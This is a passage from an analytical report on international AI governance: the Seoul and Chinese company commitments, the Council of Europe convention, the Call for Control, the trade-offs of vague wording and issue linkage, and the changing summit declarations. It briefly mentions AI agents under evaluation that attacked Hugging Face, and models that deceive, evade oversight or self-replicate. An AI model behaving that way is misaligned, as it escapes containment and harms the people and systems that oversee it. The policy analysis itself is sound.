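The main difference is that the Seoul text, unlike the Chinese one, centres on red lines and on what a company does when a model crosses one. The Chinese companies promised more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and made a specific promise about open-source models, which the Seoul text lacks. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted AI to lift the economy and to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over.

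Authorship may have mattered as much as content. According to Singer, ideas in Chinese policy last longer when officials can trace them to Chinese roots. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. A parallel text can therefore attract parties that would not sign one written by others. The Seoul commitments and the parallel Chinese ones together covered 32 companies at the end of 2024 (Zhipu signed both), twice as many as had signed in Seoul. But none of the 16 added companies promised to stop at any level of danger, which was the promise the Seoul organisers had most wanted.

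### Letting states choose how far a treaty reaches

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Between 2022 and 2024 its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The January 2023 draft covered AI systems run by public bodies or private companies, and excluded only national defence, which the Council's founding statute places outside its work.

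The United States wanted the convention to bind public authorities and let each state decide whether to extend it to companies. Press reports at the time said Britain, Canada and Israel took the same position. The US had no general federal law on private AI systems, and a treaty duty to regulate them would probably have required one. The European Commission wanted companies covered because the EU's AI Act was about to cover them, and more than a hundred civil society groups and academics publicly opposed an exemption. By December 2023 the negotiators still had not agreed, so they printed competing versions of the clause side by side.

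Article 3 of the final text combines the two positions. A party must apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

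Two parties could treat the same product differently. If a company sells software that screens job applicants, a party on the first route would have to ensure that applicants can learn of the system's use and challenge its decisions where these significantly affect their rights. A party on the second might point to its existing discrimination law and some voluntary guidance. Doing nothing would still breach the treaty, so the United States did not get a complete exemption. But another party would find it hard to prove that a particular measure was not "appropriate".

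The exemption for national security is closer to a pure opt-out. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it accepts that those activities must respect international law. The exemption is much broader than the first draft's exclusion of defence, because it can cover policing, intelligence and border control. Negotiators agreed on it more easily than on the clause on companies because EU governments had a similar interest, as the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state.

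A third exclusion, which matters more for frontier developers, covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation. Whether the convention would have covered them depends on whether that evaluation, which was meant to be sealed off, had the "potential" to interfere with anyone's rights before it went wrong.

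The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The first ten to sign were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU, and Canada, Japan and others followed in 2025. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, but none had done so a year after it opened.

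The American signature shows the risk of weakening a treaty's terms to gain a member. President Biden's administration negotiated the compromise and signed the treaty, and four months later a president who opposes international control of AI took office. Every other party keeps the choice over private companies even if the United States never ratifies. The drafters could have limited the looser terms to states that ratified within a few years, tying the concession to the membership it was meant to secure.

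### Leaving the institution open

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared the institution they had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The Greek news site Enikos reports that Stubb told Politico he too would prefer a body of this kind within the UN system, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it involved the UN. Both Enikos and DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump.

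In the version of the Call that Finland's president published, the leaders ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" and to build on existing mechanisms. They list what the institution should be able to do, including setting standards and enabling verification, but don't say where it would be based, who would pay for it or by when states should decide. A government could hold one meeting, conclude that no institution is needed and still have done what the Call asks.

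This openness allowed different readings from the first day. The Hindustan Times described the proposal as an institution "under the UN framework". Støre told Politico he would be encouraged if the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 took up the work, because they are more focused than the UN. A government that disliked the UN and one that insisted on it could both have signed.

The word "mandatory" is similarly ambiguous in the leaders' call for companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". It could mean that the law should require the tests, or that each company should require them under its own rules, as many developers already do. Most of the signatory states would need new legislation under the first reading, but would have to do almost nothing under the second.

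The open wording was written for the US government, which still did not sign. Trump objects to international control itself, so putting the institution somewhere else could not have satisfied him. France and Britain did not sign either, but hostility to the UN is unlikely to be the reason, because both hold permanent seats on its Security Council. Italy and Poland were also missing from the signatories at the launch, according to Enikos.

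Other wording may have attracted more signatures. The leaders said oversight must not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries, and that countries in every region should have scientific expertise and trusted evaluators. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed.

Counts of the signatories vary. Finland's list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in the Dutch government's copy, and Enikos counted 22 countries. France is not on Finland's list, and Stanciuc confirms that it was still missing on 22 September. The Call remained open to new names. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's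 *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), but attending did not count as signing. Romania's foreign minister took part, for example, although no Romanian was an original signatory.

### The argument for vague wording

Diplomats call deliberate vagueness "constructive ambiguity". Its defenders argue that a loose text keeps doubtful governments in the negotiations, where evidence and habit can bring them closer to the others, and that the parties can add precision later. Their best example is the protection of the ozone layer. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, states agreed to take "appropriate measures" but set no limits on any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century.

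Drafters can also be precise too early. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of computing power will miss a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below it. The Institute for Law & AI calls this the "governance misspecification problem", in which a proxy stops tracking what lawmakers cared about and the rule becomes useless or even harmful. It examines two such proxies in current AI rules, "frontier AI" and compute thresholds. A treaty that fixed a compute threshold in 2024 might have needed an amendment by 2026, and amending a treaty usually requires another round of ratification.

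Whether a vague text is the better choice depends on what the willing members could achieve without the sceptics. Let *N* be the protection they would get from a precise rule among themselves, *v* the protection from a vague text that everyone signs, and *W* the extra protection if everyone later accepts a precise rule. The chance of reaching that later rule is *p* after a vague text and *q* after a narrow one. The vague text is better if

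*v* + *p* × *W* > *N* + *q* × *W*

which is the same as *p* − *q* > (*N* − *v*) / *W*.

Suppose *W* is 100, *N* is 20 and *v* is 2. The vague text is then the better choice only if it raises the chance of a later precise rule by more than 18 percentage points. If the willing members could protect themselves much less on their own, so that *N* is 5, an increase of more than 3 points is enough. The signatories of the Call are closer to the second case. Few frontier developers train their models in those 20 countries, so a strict rule among those countries would have had a limited effect, except through conditions on sales in their markets, and they gave up little by choosing vague wording. The EU as a whole would give up more, because it already has a law that developers must follow to sell there.

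### The argument against it

Critics reply that a vague text hides a disagreement without reducing it. The parties have different ideas of what they have promised and discover the difference when they need the rule. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the provisions in the Council of Europe's draft were so general that parties would apply them in different ways.

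Vagueness also makes a breach harder to prove. Suppose a company gains 8 by releasing a model without a promised test and loses 20 if others can prove that it broke its word. It keeps the promise only if the chance of proof is above 8/20, or 40%. With a clear rule and a 75% chance of proof, it expects to lose 15, so it runs the test. If vague wording lets it argue that a brief internal check was "testing", and the chance of proof falls to 25%, it expects to lose only 5 and skips the test. To get the same compliance with the vague wording, a government would have to raise the penalty above 32.

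A loosely worded text may also replace action that governments could take now. According to cash.ch, Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch wants governments to enforce existing law instead, and thinks they are losing control over the companies that make the technology rather than the technology itself. His objection is strongest against governments that have powers over developers but do not use them, and weaker against Kenya or Iceland, which have little to enforce against a company in California.

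The ozone case supports the defenders of loose texts less than it first appears to. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, and chemical companies soon had reason to expect that they could sell substitutes. The convention gave governments a place to act on these developments but didn't cause them. The climate convention of 1992 was also vague about cuts in emissions. The United States, whose reluctance had shaped that text, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, in which governments agreed on binding targets five years later.

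### Whether any of the AI texts became more precise

The Seoul commitments have had the clearest follow-up, in legislation. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU's code of practice asks companies that sign its safety chapter to define measurable risk tiers, and they can sign that chapter without signing the others. In both places each company still sets its own threshold, but in California a company can now be fined for breaking its published policy, when in 2024 it risked only criticism.

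This partly supports the defenders of loose drafting. The companies had already written their policies when lawmakers asked for them, which probably made the laws easier to pass and to obey. It is harder to show that the Seoul text caused the laws, since several companies had such policies before the summit. The laws also apply only to companies that do business in California or Europe, so they would cover most of the Chinese developers missing from Seoul only when those developers sell there.

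The Chinese industry alliance that led the 2024 commitments works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Singer reports that its working groups drew up a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that this work laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Loose promises by Chinese companies may thus be a better guide to future law than similar promises elsewhere. If the pattern holds, though, any new rules would reflect the 2024 commitments, which did not include a point at which the companies would stop.

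The Council of Europe has not tightened Article 3. In November 2024 its AI committee adopted a detailed method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, which parties are free to ignore. Each party's declaration on private companies could add a different kind of precision, because it must state which route the party has chosen. Other governments could then at least hold the party to that declaration, although the party may change it later.

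The Call has progressed least. After the October meeting, experts from interested states were to discuss "possible international mechanisms", according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. That wording is no more specific than September's, and arguably less, since a mechanism need not be an institution. Five weeks is a short time for any diplomatic process, so the lack of progress is weak evidence about whether the institution will eventually be set up.

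The Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call, is a separate, more detailed text with some of the same supporters, including Finland. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the declaration's evaluations are to cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results are to go into a public directory. Developers promised shutdown mechanisms, with qualifiers, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Britain and Japan, which had not signed the Call in September, took part in the meeting. The discussion was more detailed than September's, but Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, still asked for the freedom that loose wording gives, stressing afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

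## When adding issues makes agreement possible, and when it prevents it

Negotiators can win over a sceptical party by loosening a rule's wording so that it requires less. They can also keep a demanding rule and add a second issue on which the sceptic stands to gain. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that governments behind the best-known linkage proposals mostly wanted to extend their power from one field to another. The paper offers a different reason for linking issues, which is that each government may want something the other can give up with little loss, so both gain by settling the two issues together.

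### A package of two issues

A worried state wants a sceptical state to adopt a safety-testing rule. The rule is worth 6 to the worried state and −3 to the sceptic, which expects more burden than protection. The sceptic wants to buy advanced chips that the worried state controls. Access is worth 5 to the sceptic and −2 to the worried state, which would give up part of its technological lead. Each proposal fails alone because one state would lose by it. Together, the proposals give the worried state 6 − 2 = 4 and the sceptic 5 − 3 = 2, so both sign.

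Someone then proposes to add a limit on military uses of AI, worth −5 to the worried state and +1 to the sceptic. The totals become −1 and +3, so the worried state refuses the whole package. The sceptic could offer compensation, but it would not give up 5 for a limit it values at 1, so the two states do better to leave the limit out.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats issues and parties as things negotiators can add or subtract. Adding or subtracting either one can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy the zone of possible agreement (the deals that every needed party prefers to no deal). The table applies this to the example. Its last row adds a duty to report serious incidents, which is worth 2 to each state and would pass on its own.

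| Proposal | Worried state | Sceptical state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | +6 | −3 | Sceptic refuses |
| Chip access | −2 | +5 | Worried state refuses |
| Safety rule and chip access | +4 | +2 | Both sign |
| Safety rule, chip access and military limit | −1 | +3 | Worried state refuses |
| Safety rule and incident reporting | +8 | −1 | Sceptic refuses |

The worried state could offer money instead of chips. To leave the sceptic with the same gain of 2, it would have to pay 5, keeping only 1 of its 6. Offering chips leaves it with more, because the sceptic values them more than the worried state does. If governments could pay each other freely, though, they would not need linkage. The sceptic could buy the chips, the worried state could buy the sceptic's signature, and the two separate deals would produce the same combined gain of 6. Linkage is useful because voters and legislatures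 often object to paying a foreign government to change its policy.

Adding a party can help too. Suppose a third state makes the chips, and would lose 2 by supplying them and gain 1 from the safety rule. It refuses at first because it would lose more than it gains. But the worried state no longer loses anything by supplying chips itself, so it can pay the supplier 2 and still gain 4, while the sceptic gains 2 and the supplier gains 1. The drawback is that any of three governments can now stop the deal.

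The same package can also be a threat. Suppose the sceptic already buys the chips, and the worried state says it will end the sales unless the sceptic adopts the rule. The sceptic signs because it would lose 3 by adopting the rule and 5 by losing the chips. The agreement's text might be identical to the one in the exchange, but the sceptic is worse off than before the talks. Tollison and Willett contrasted this use of power with mutual exchange. The threat also gives the sceptic a reason to look for another supplier.

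### How much each side must want what the other has

The exchange works only if the two states value the subjects differently enough. Let *G* be the worried state's gain from the rule and *L* the sceptic's loss from it. Let *C* be the worried state's cost of giving full access to chips and *B* the sceptic's benefit. If the worried state grants a share *x* of full access, it gains from the package when *G* > *xC*, and the sceptic gains when *xB* > *L*. Both conditions hold when

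*L* / *B* < *x* < *G* / *C*

With the numbers above, *x* must be more than 0.6 and less than 3. Since nobody can grant more than full access, the two states will bargain over shares between 60% and 100%. At 60%, the sceptic breaks even and the worried state gains 4.8. If the worried state lost 10 instead of 2 by granting full access, *x* would have to be both above and below 0.6, so no share would work. A deal therefore requires that the sceptic want chips and that the worried state lose less by sharing them than it gains from the rule.

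The worried state has a surplus of 4, so it can accept a further issue only if it would lose less than 4 by doing so. It would lose 5 by accepting the military limit. The same restriction applies to every member the deal needs. A coalition can ignore the losses of a member it doesn't need, because the deal can go ahead if that member leaves.

Each state must also be able to deliver its part. Suppose the sceptic adopts the rule immediately and cannot easily reverse it, while the worried state's legislature has yet to approve the chip sales. If the sceptic puts the chance of approval at *p*, its expected gain from the package is 5*p* − 3, so it should refuse unless *p* is above 60%. The worried state's leader may therefore fail to persuade the sceptic even if the offer is sincere.

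### Winning approval at home

A leader negotiates with foreign governments and with groups at home at the same time, and any deal has to satisfy both. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap. Putnam uses "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader can't keep a promise made abroad because the deal fails to win approval at home.

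Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to free US oil prices from government control by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. The governments kept almost all of these promises. Putnam found that each policy already had supporters inside the government that adopted it, but they had been too weak to win on their own.

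The Bonn package let American supporters of higher oil prices offer their opponents jobs in export industries in return, a trade some opponents would accept. Those jobs depended on faster growth in Germany, which US politicians could secure only through an international deal. Putnam calls this "synergistic linkage". It doesn't change people's preferences, but it gives them an option that domestic politics alone could not.

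A vote on the AI package could go the same way. Suppose 40 of the 100 members of the sceptical state's legislature support the safety rule. Another 15 dislike it but represent districts that want data centres, so they will accept the rule if it brings chips. The package passes with 55 votes. But in the worried state, 60 members might support the rule and 15 of those might refuse to export chips, leaving 45 votes. The package would fail even though it is worth +4 to the country as a whole. The political scientist Boram Lee writes that the United States has long used linkage to build domestic support for freer trade, but adding a subject can also lose votes, as it does in the worried state.

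Division within a country can make a deal easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of voters would accept only deal A, another 45% would accept only deal B, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal would win 55% of the vote if the alternative were no deal, so a foreign government can choose between them. If 90% of voters would accept only A, the foreign government would have to accept A or get no deal.

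Legislatures can also break a package by approving only the parts they like. In trade talks in the 1960s, US negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress did not approve the change. A 1974 law then guaranteed that Congress would vote on a trade agreement as a whole. That helps when an agreement is approved through ordinary legislation, but a US treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it.

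### Three different things that people call widening

When diplomats propose to widen talks, they may mean that one member will supply something another wants, such as access to chips. The worried state promises this access, the sceptic values it, and each gets what it wants from the deal only if the other does too.

They may instead mean that the text will discuss something several members care about. A coalition might add a chapter on AI and employment because voters are anxious about their jobs. The chapter may bring more governments to the meeting or make the text easier to defend at home. But if it commits nobody to anything, it might be worth 1 to the worried state and nothing to the sceptic, so it would not compensate the sceptic for the 3 it would lose from the safety rule.

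A third proposal is to merge separate negotiations so that they end together. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) uses "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements cover several subjects at once. Merging can put the chips and the safety rule in the same talks, but someone still has to offer one in exchange for the other. If the merged talks cover the safety rule and incident reporting instead, the sceptic refuses the combined text, and both states lose a reporting duty they would have adopted separately.

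Merging issues also brings in more ministries. Putnam notes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. In the Law of the Sea talks, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each department sets the national position on its own issue, the combined demands are almost certain to be unacceptable abroad. Someone above the departments has to be able to give up some demands on one issue to gain on another.

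### Trade offers in alliance talks

Successful packages are easy to find because they produce treaties, but testing whether linkage helped also requires finding talks in which governments tried it and failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work*, combined a database of military alliances with failed European alliance negotiations he found in published diplomatic histories. His full collection covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. States usually negotiate trade and alliances separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks was probably a deliberate attempt at linkage.

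Poast compared negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. The offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. But historians may have left out some trade offers from failed talks, which would make trade offers look more effective than they were. When Poast accounted for this with mild assumptions about the missing offers, the effect could be no larger than 23 points.

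He later applied the method to 1815–1859 and found the reverse, with trade offers lowering the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. He urges caution because the sample is small, and suggests that European governments saw little value in trade agreements before Britain and France signed a major one in 1860. This only partly fits the exchange theory, because an unwanted offer should barely change the chance of agreement. Perhaps diplomats made trade offers in the most difficult talks, or the offers were really demands. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, but refused when Britain asked it to open those colonies to trade.

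Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included any economic offer, and 12 of those offers concerned trade, so a few cases could change the result. The offers also weren't made at random. Diplomats may have offered trade when they already trusted the other side, and comparing similar negotiations corrects only for differences that the researcher measured. The data also leave out alliances that governments never tried to negotiate. States that began talks presumably saw some use in an ally, but a government that doubts the danger of AI may see no use in a safety rule. Poast's results make it plausible that adding something the other side values can help willing negotiators agree, but they don't show how likely this is in AI talks.

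### Farm trade and the strength of the link

Governments resist opening their farm markets more than almost any other trade reform. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) compared 156 negotiations in which the United States pressed Japan to open its farm markets with 114 involving the European Union, all between 1970 and 1999. She recorded whether each negotiation ended in no, minor or major liberalisation. She also scored how closely the talks tied agriculture to other sectors, from 0 for talks on farm goods alone to 3 for a binding package that included other sectors.

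With other conditions held at their averages, moving from no linkage between issues to the strongest linkage raised the estimated chance of major liberalisation by Japan by 70 percentage points, give or take 11. The strongest US threats raised it by 38 points, and a ruling that Japan had broken the rules of the GATT, the world trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, raised it by 66. Linkage also made European concessions more likely, but rulings had no detectable effect there. *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) again finds that linking farm and industrial issues encouraged liberalisation in both Japan and Europe.

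Her explanation resembles Putnam's. Japanese exporters had little reason to argue with farmers while the talks concerned only food. In the Uruguay Round, a set of world trade talks that ran from 1986 to 1994, exporters could get better access to foreign markets only if agriculture was settled too. When the head of the GATT put all the subjects into one draft in December 1991, Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan ended its ban on rice imports in 1993. It also passed a $6 billion package for rural areas, so the farmers who lost from the deal received something. In 1998, Asian and Pacific governments discussed trade in many sectors but let each country choose its own pace. Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses stayed largely silent.

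Davis counted each product as a separate case, so one large negotiation can produce many cases. The Uruguay Round accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, and for most of the top linkage scores. Those cases shared timing, membership and politics, any of which could explain part of the effect. They are also not independent, so the true margin of error is probably wider than 11 points. When the Japanese model used the consultations that precede rulings instead of the rulings themselves, the coefficient on linkage fell from 0.72 to 0.33 but remained statistically significant.

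The sample contains only barriers that the United States chose to challenge in negotiations. It cannot show what would have happened to the barriers the United States left alone, or how linkage works when the country making the demand has less to offer. A tariff is also easier to observe than the quality of a safety test, so governments can more readily tell whether they received what they bargained for. Still, the study suggests that merely placing subjects on the same agenda achieves much less than making agreement on each depend on agreement on the others.

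### What linkage can cost

Offering chips for a signature, like offering money, gives a member a reason to exaggerate its doubts. Suppose the sceptic secretly gains 1 from the safety rule and would have signed for nothing. If it claims to lose 3, it gets the chips, which raises its gain from 1 to 6 and lowers the worried state's from 6 to 4. If two more states whose signatures are needed do the same, the worried state has to supply chips three times, which uses up its entire gain of 6.

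Negotiators expect some bluffing about domestic constraints. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about them "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". But a bluff can prevent a deal that both sides want. If a sceptic claims it would lose 6 from the rule and the worried state can offer only chips worth 5, the worried state may give up. False reluctance can also help a deal. Schmidt publicly resisted the Bonn spending plan that other governments wanted, although he privately favoured it. His apparent reluctance helped get the plan adopted, because the foreign pressure helped him overcome opponents in his own coalition and the central bank.

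Linkage also takes time. Touval, in *Multilateral Negotiation*, notes that people often regard talks among many parties on many issues as cumbersome but still accept them as an effective way to reach a settlement. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that Tollison and Willett, as well as Sebenius, stressed the added burden of negotiating. Two subjects allow one pairwise trade-off, while ten allow 45, and each government has to work out what it would accept on every one.

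Delay matters less if the narrow rule would have failed anyway, since a late agreement may be better than none. Whether it is better depends on how quickly the rule loses value. If the safety rule's value to the worried state falls by 1 with each year of delay, the package is worth 4 to that state now, 1 after three years and nothing after four. Tariffs were still worth cutting when the Uruguay Round ended after more than seven years, but a testing rule written for today's AI models might not be worth much after that long.

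The most serious drawback of adding issues is that one dispute can block the whole agreement. If negotiators have a 90% chance of settling each of five issues, and the chances are independent, an all-or-nothing package has only a 59% chance of success. With ten issues the chance falls to 35%, whereas separate talks would settle nine of the ten on average. In 1990, Latin American governments walked out of a Uruguay Round meeting in Brussels because the United States, Europe and Japan would not agree on farm reform, and this held up unrelated issues.

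In Davis's account of the round, the walkout showed exporters everywhere that they would get nothing without an agreement on farming, which made them press their governments harder. In an earlier round in the 1970s, countries could pick among ten agreements, and the link between farming and industry was weak. The chances of settling each subject are therefore not independent, because the prospect of losing the whole package can make a government yield on one part. But this works only if the members are willing to let the whole package fail, which will sometimes happen.

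A coalition can limit the damage by linking only the issues where one side concedes something in return for a concession on another. In the example, the safety rule and the chips would be linked, so if one fell through, the other would too. Incident reporting, which both states want anyway, would go into a separate agreement that they could keep even if the chip deal collapsed.

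## How the AI summits and the United Nations changed their agendas

Between 2023 and early 2026, governments added energy, jobs and access to technology to the agenda of four international AI summits, a series that had begun with safety. They did not link the subjects to one another, so no government had to accept a safety rule to get something on the other subjects. Supporters of a wide agenda expect it to attract governments that have little interest in frontier models. The number of countries endorsing the declarations grew from 28 at Bletchley Park in 2023 to 86 in New Delhi in 2026, but over the same period the organisers also invited more countries and the safety content shrank.

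### The four declarations

The table compares what governments agreed and leaves out the promises companies made in Seoul. It draws on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* and on the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes separate texts from leaders and ministers. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and the New Delhi text is in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

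| Declaration | Subjects | Severe risks | Endorsed by | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Mostly frontier safety; development and capacity-building in brief | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK, China and India | Russia |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | No specific danger; support for safety institutes and joint research | 10 countries and the EU, including the US and UK | China, India |
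| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | The same three, with energy use and worker training | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that evade human oversight; a plan to identify thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and India | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access, inclusion, energy, work, market concentration, international governance | None; the only risk named is to "information integrity" | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | US, UK |
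| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI resources, growth, skills, science, energy efficiency, social empowerment, security | None; the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear | 86 countries and two organisations at launch, including the US, UK, China and Russia | Nigeria, South Africa |

The number of countries is a poor measure of breadth when a few of them host most of the technology. According to the UN panel's 2026 figures, the United States has 75% of computing power and China has 15%. If those shares are applied to all four summits, the countries that endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts had at least 90%, those behind the Seoul ministers' text had between 75% and 85%, and the Paris signatories had between 15% and 25%. Paris had twice as many countries as Bletchley but less than a third of the computing power. The shares were probably somewhat different in 2023, but not by enough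 to reverse that comparison.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Even in the Bletchley text, the governments went beyond safety and mentioned the UN's development goals, the digital divide and help for developing countries. Natorski finds the same pairing of opportunities and risks across international texts on AI.

Most of the Bletchley agenda was still about frontier models, which may have made agreement easier. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, suggested that vague long-term dangers may unite 27 countries more readily than current disputes over copyright or election disinformation, which they thought the summit had neglected. If they are right, a narrow agenda can attract rivals when its subject is far enough from their existing disputes.

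The Bletchley governments also promised very little. On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and several AI companies as participants, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul leaders' declaration six months later.

In Seoul, governments both widened the agenda and strengthened its safety content. Leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ministers addressed energy consumption, worker training and equal access to AI's benefits, and described severe risks in more detail than the texts of the other three summits did. They listed models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds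 at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

Three Bletchley signatories (Brazil, China and Ireland) are not listed in the ministers' text, which adds Mexico and New Zealand. There is little public evidence that the stricter safety language caused China's absence. The United States and Britain accepted both the added subjects and the stricter language.

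### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India co-chaired it. The signatories of the summit's statement announced a platform to help countries build AI for the public interest, with support for data, computing power and training. They welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency, and another network to study AI's effects on jobs. They wrote three sentences on safety, praising the earlier summits and promising to continue work on information integrity and transparency. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

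Twenty-two of the 58 states that signed in Paris, including China and India, had endorsed the Bletchley text when it was adopted. Another 21 were EU members, which the EU had represented at Bletchley. The other 15 included South Africa, Senegal and Kazakhstan, and some of the 15 had also joined an earlier text. Six of the original Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris: the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye.

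The US government did not publish detailed objections to the statement. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation" that could hold back the industry. He also said hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain cited its "national interest". A government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with harder questions of national security.

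Britain's stated reason for its refusal suggests that it wanted more on security. The added subjects do not explain the refusal well, since Britain had accepted similar subjects in Seoul, though under a different government, and signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the Paris summit. The United States could not have shared Britain's reason, because Vance was complaining about too much attention to safety. A stronger safety section might have persuaded Britain to sign but given the United States another reason to refuse.

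The added subjects may have mattered more to the United States. President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and immediately begun withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. In March 2025 his government told the UN that it rejected the Sustainable Development Goals, which the summit statement mentioned in its opening paragraph. The statement also mentioned gender equality and reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI. The administration could have objected to any of these, or to international governance altogether.

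Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, but the prime minister's office denied it. The two governments acted together again a year later in New Delhi, where both endorsed a text that had a section on secure AI but did not mention national security, and that had even less on global governance than the one Britain had called inadequate. Britain's endorsement fits the suspicion, but it may also have thought the text was too weak to be worth refusing.

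### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

India's AI Impact Summit had seven themes, including skills, science, economic growth and wider access to AI resources. A government could endorse the summit's declaration without changing any policy. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and governments "take note" of a charter on spreading AI technology, a collection of successful uses and a set of principles for retraining workers. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

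Complying with the summit declaration required almost nothing, so even a government that expected very little protection from it could sign. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that analysts had predicted the lack of concrete commitments, partly because the summit covered so much. According to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026), critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

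The weak wording on security was in place before the delegations arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft dated 10 February, eight days before the official opening date, and the draft's security section matches the final one. The draft had already been revised, so governments may have removed stronger language earlier, in private.

The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part, so roughly a quarter had not endorsed the text at launch. Seven states that had signed in Paris are missing from the embassy's list, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand. These states did not necessarily refuse, because some governments endorsed late. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations.

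The same American administration refused a broad text in Paris in 2025 and endorsed another in New Delhi in 2026, so it did not object to a broad agenda as such. Its objections were more likely to the parts of the Paris text that New Delhi changed. The New Delhi text still covers energy efficiency, workers and access for poorer countries, but it leaves out the Sustainable Development Goals, gender equality, human rights and the UN's plans for AI governance, and it adds respect for "national sovereignty".

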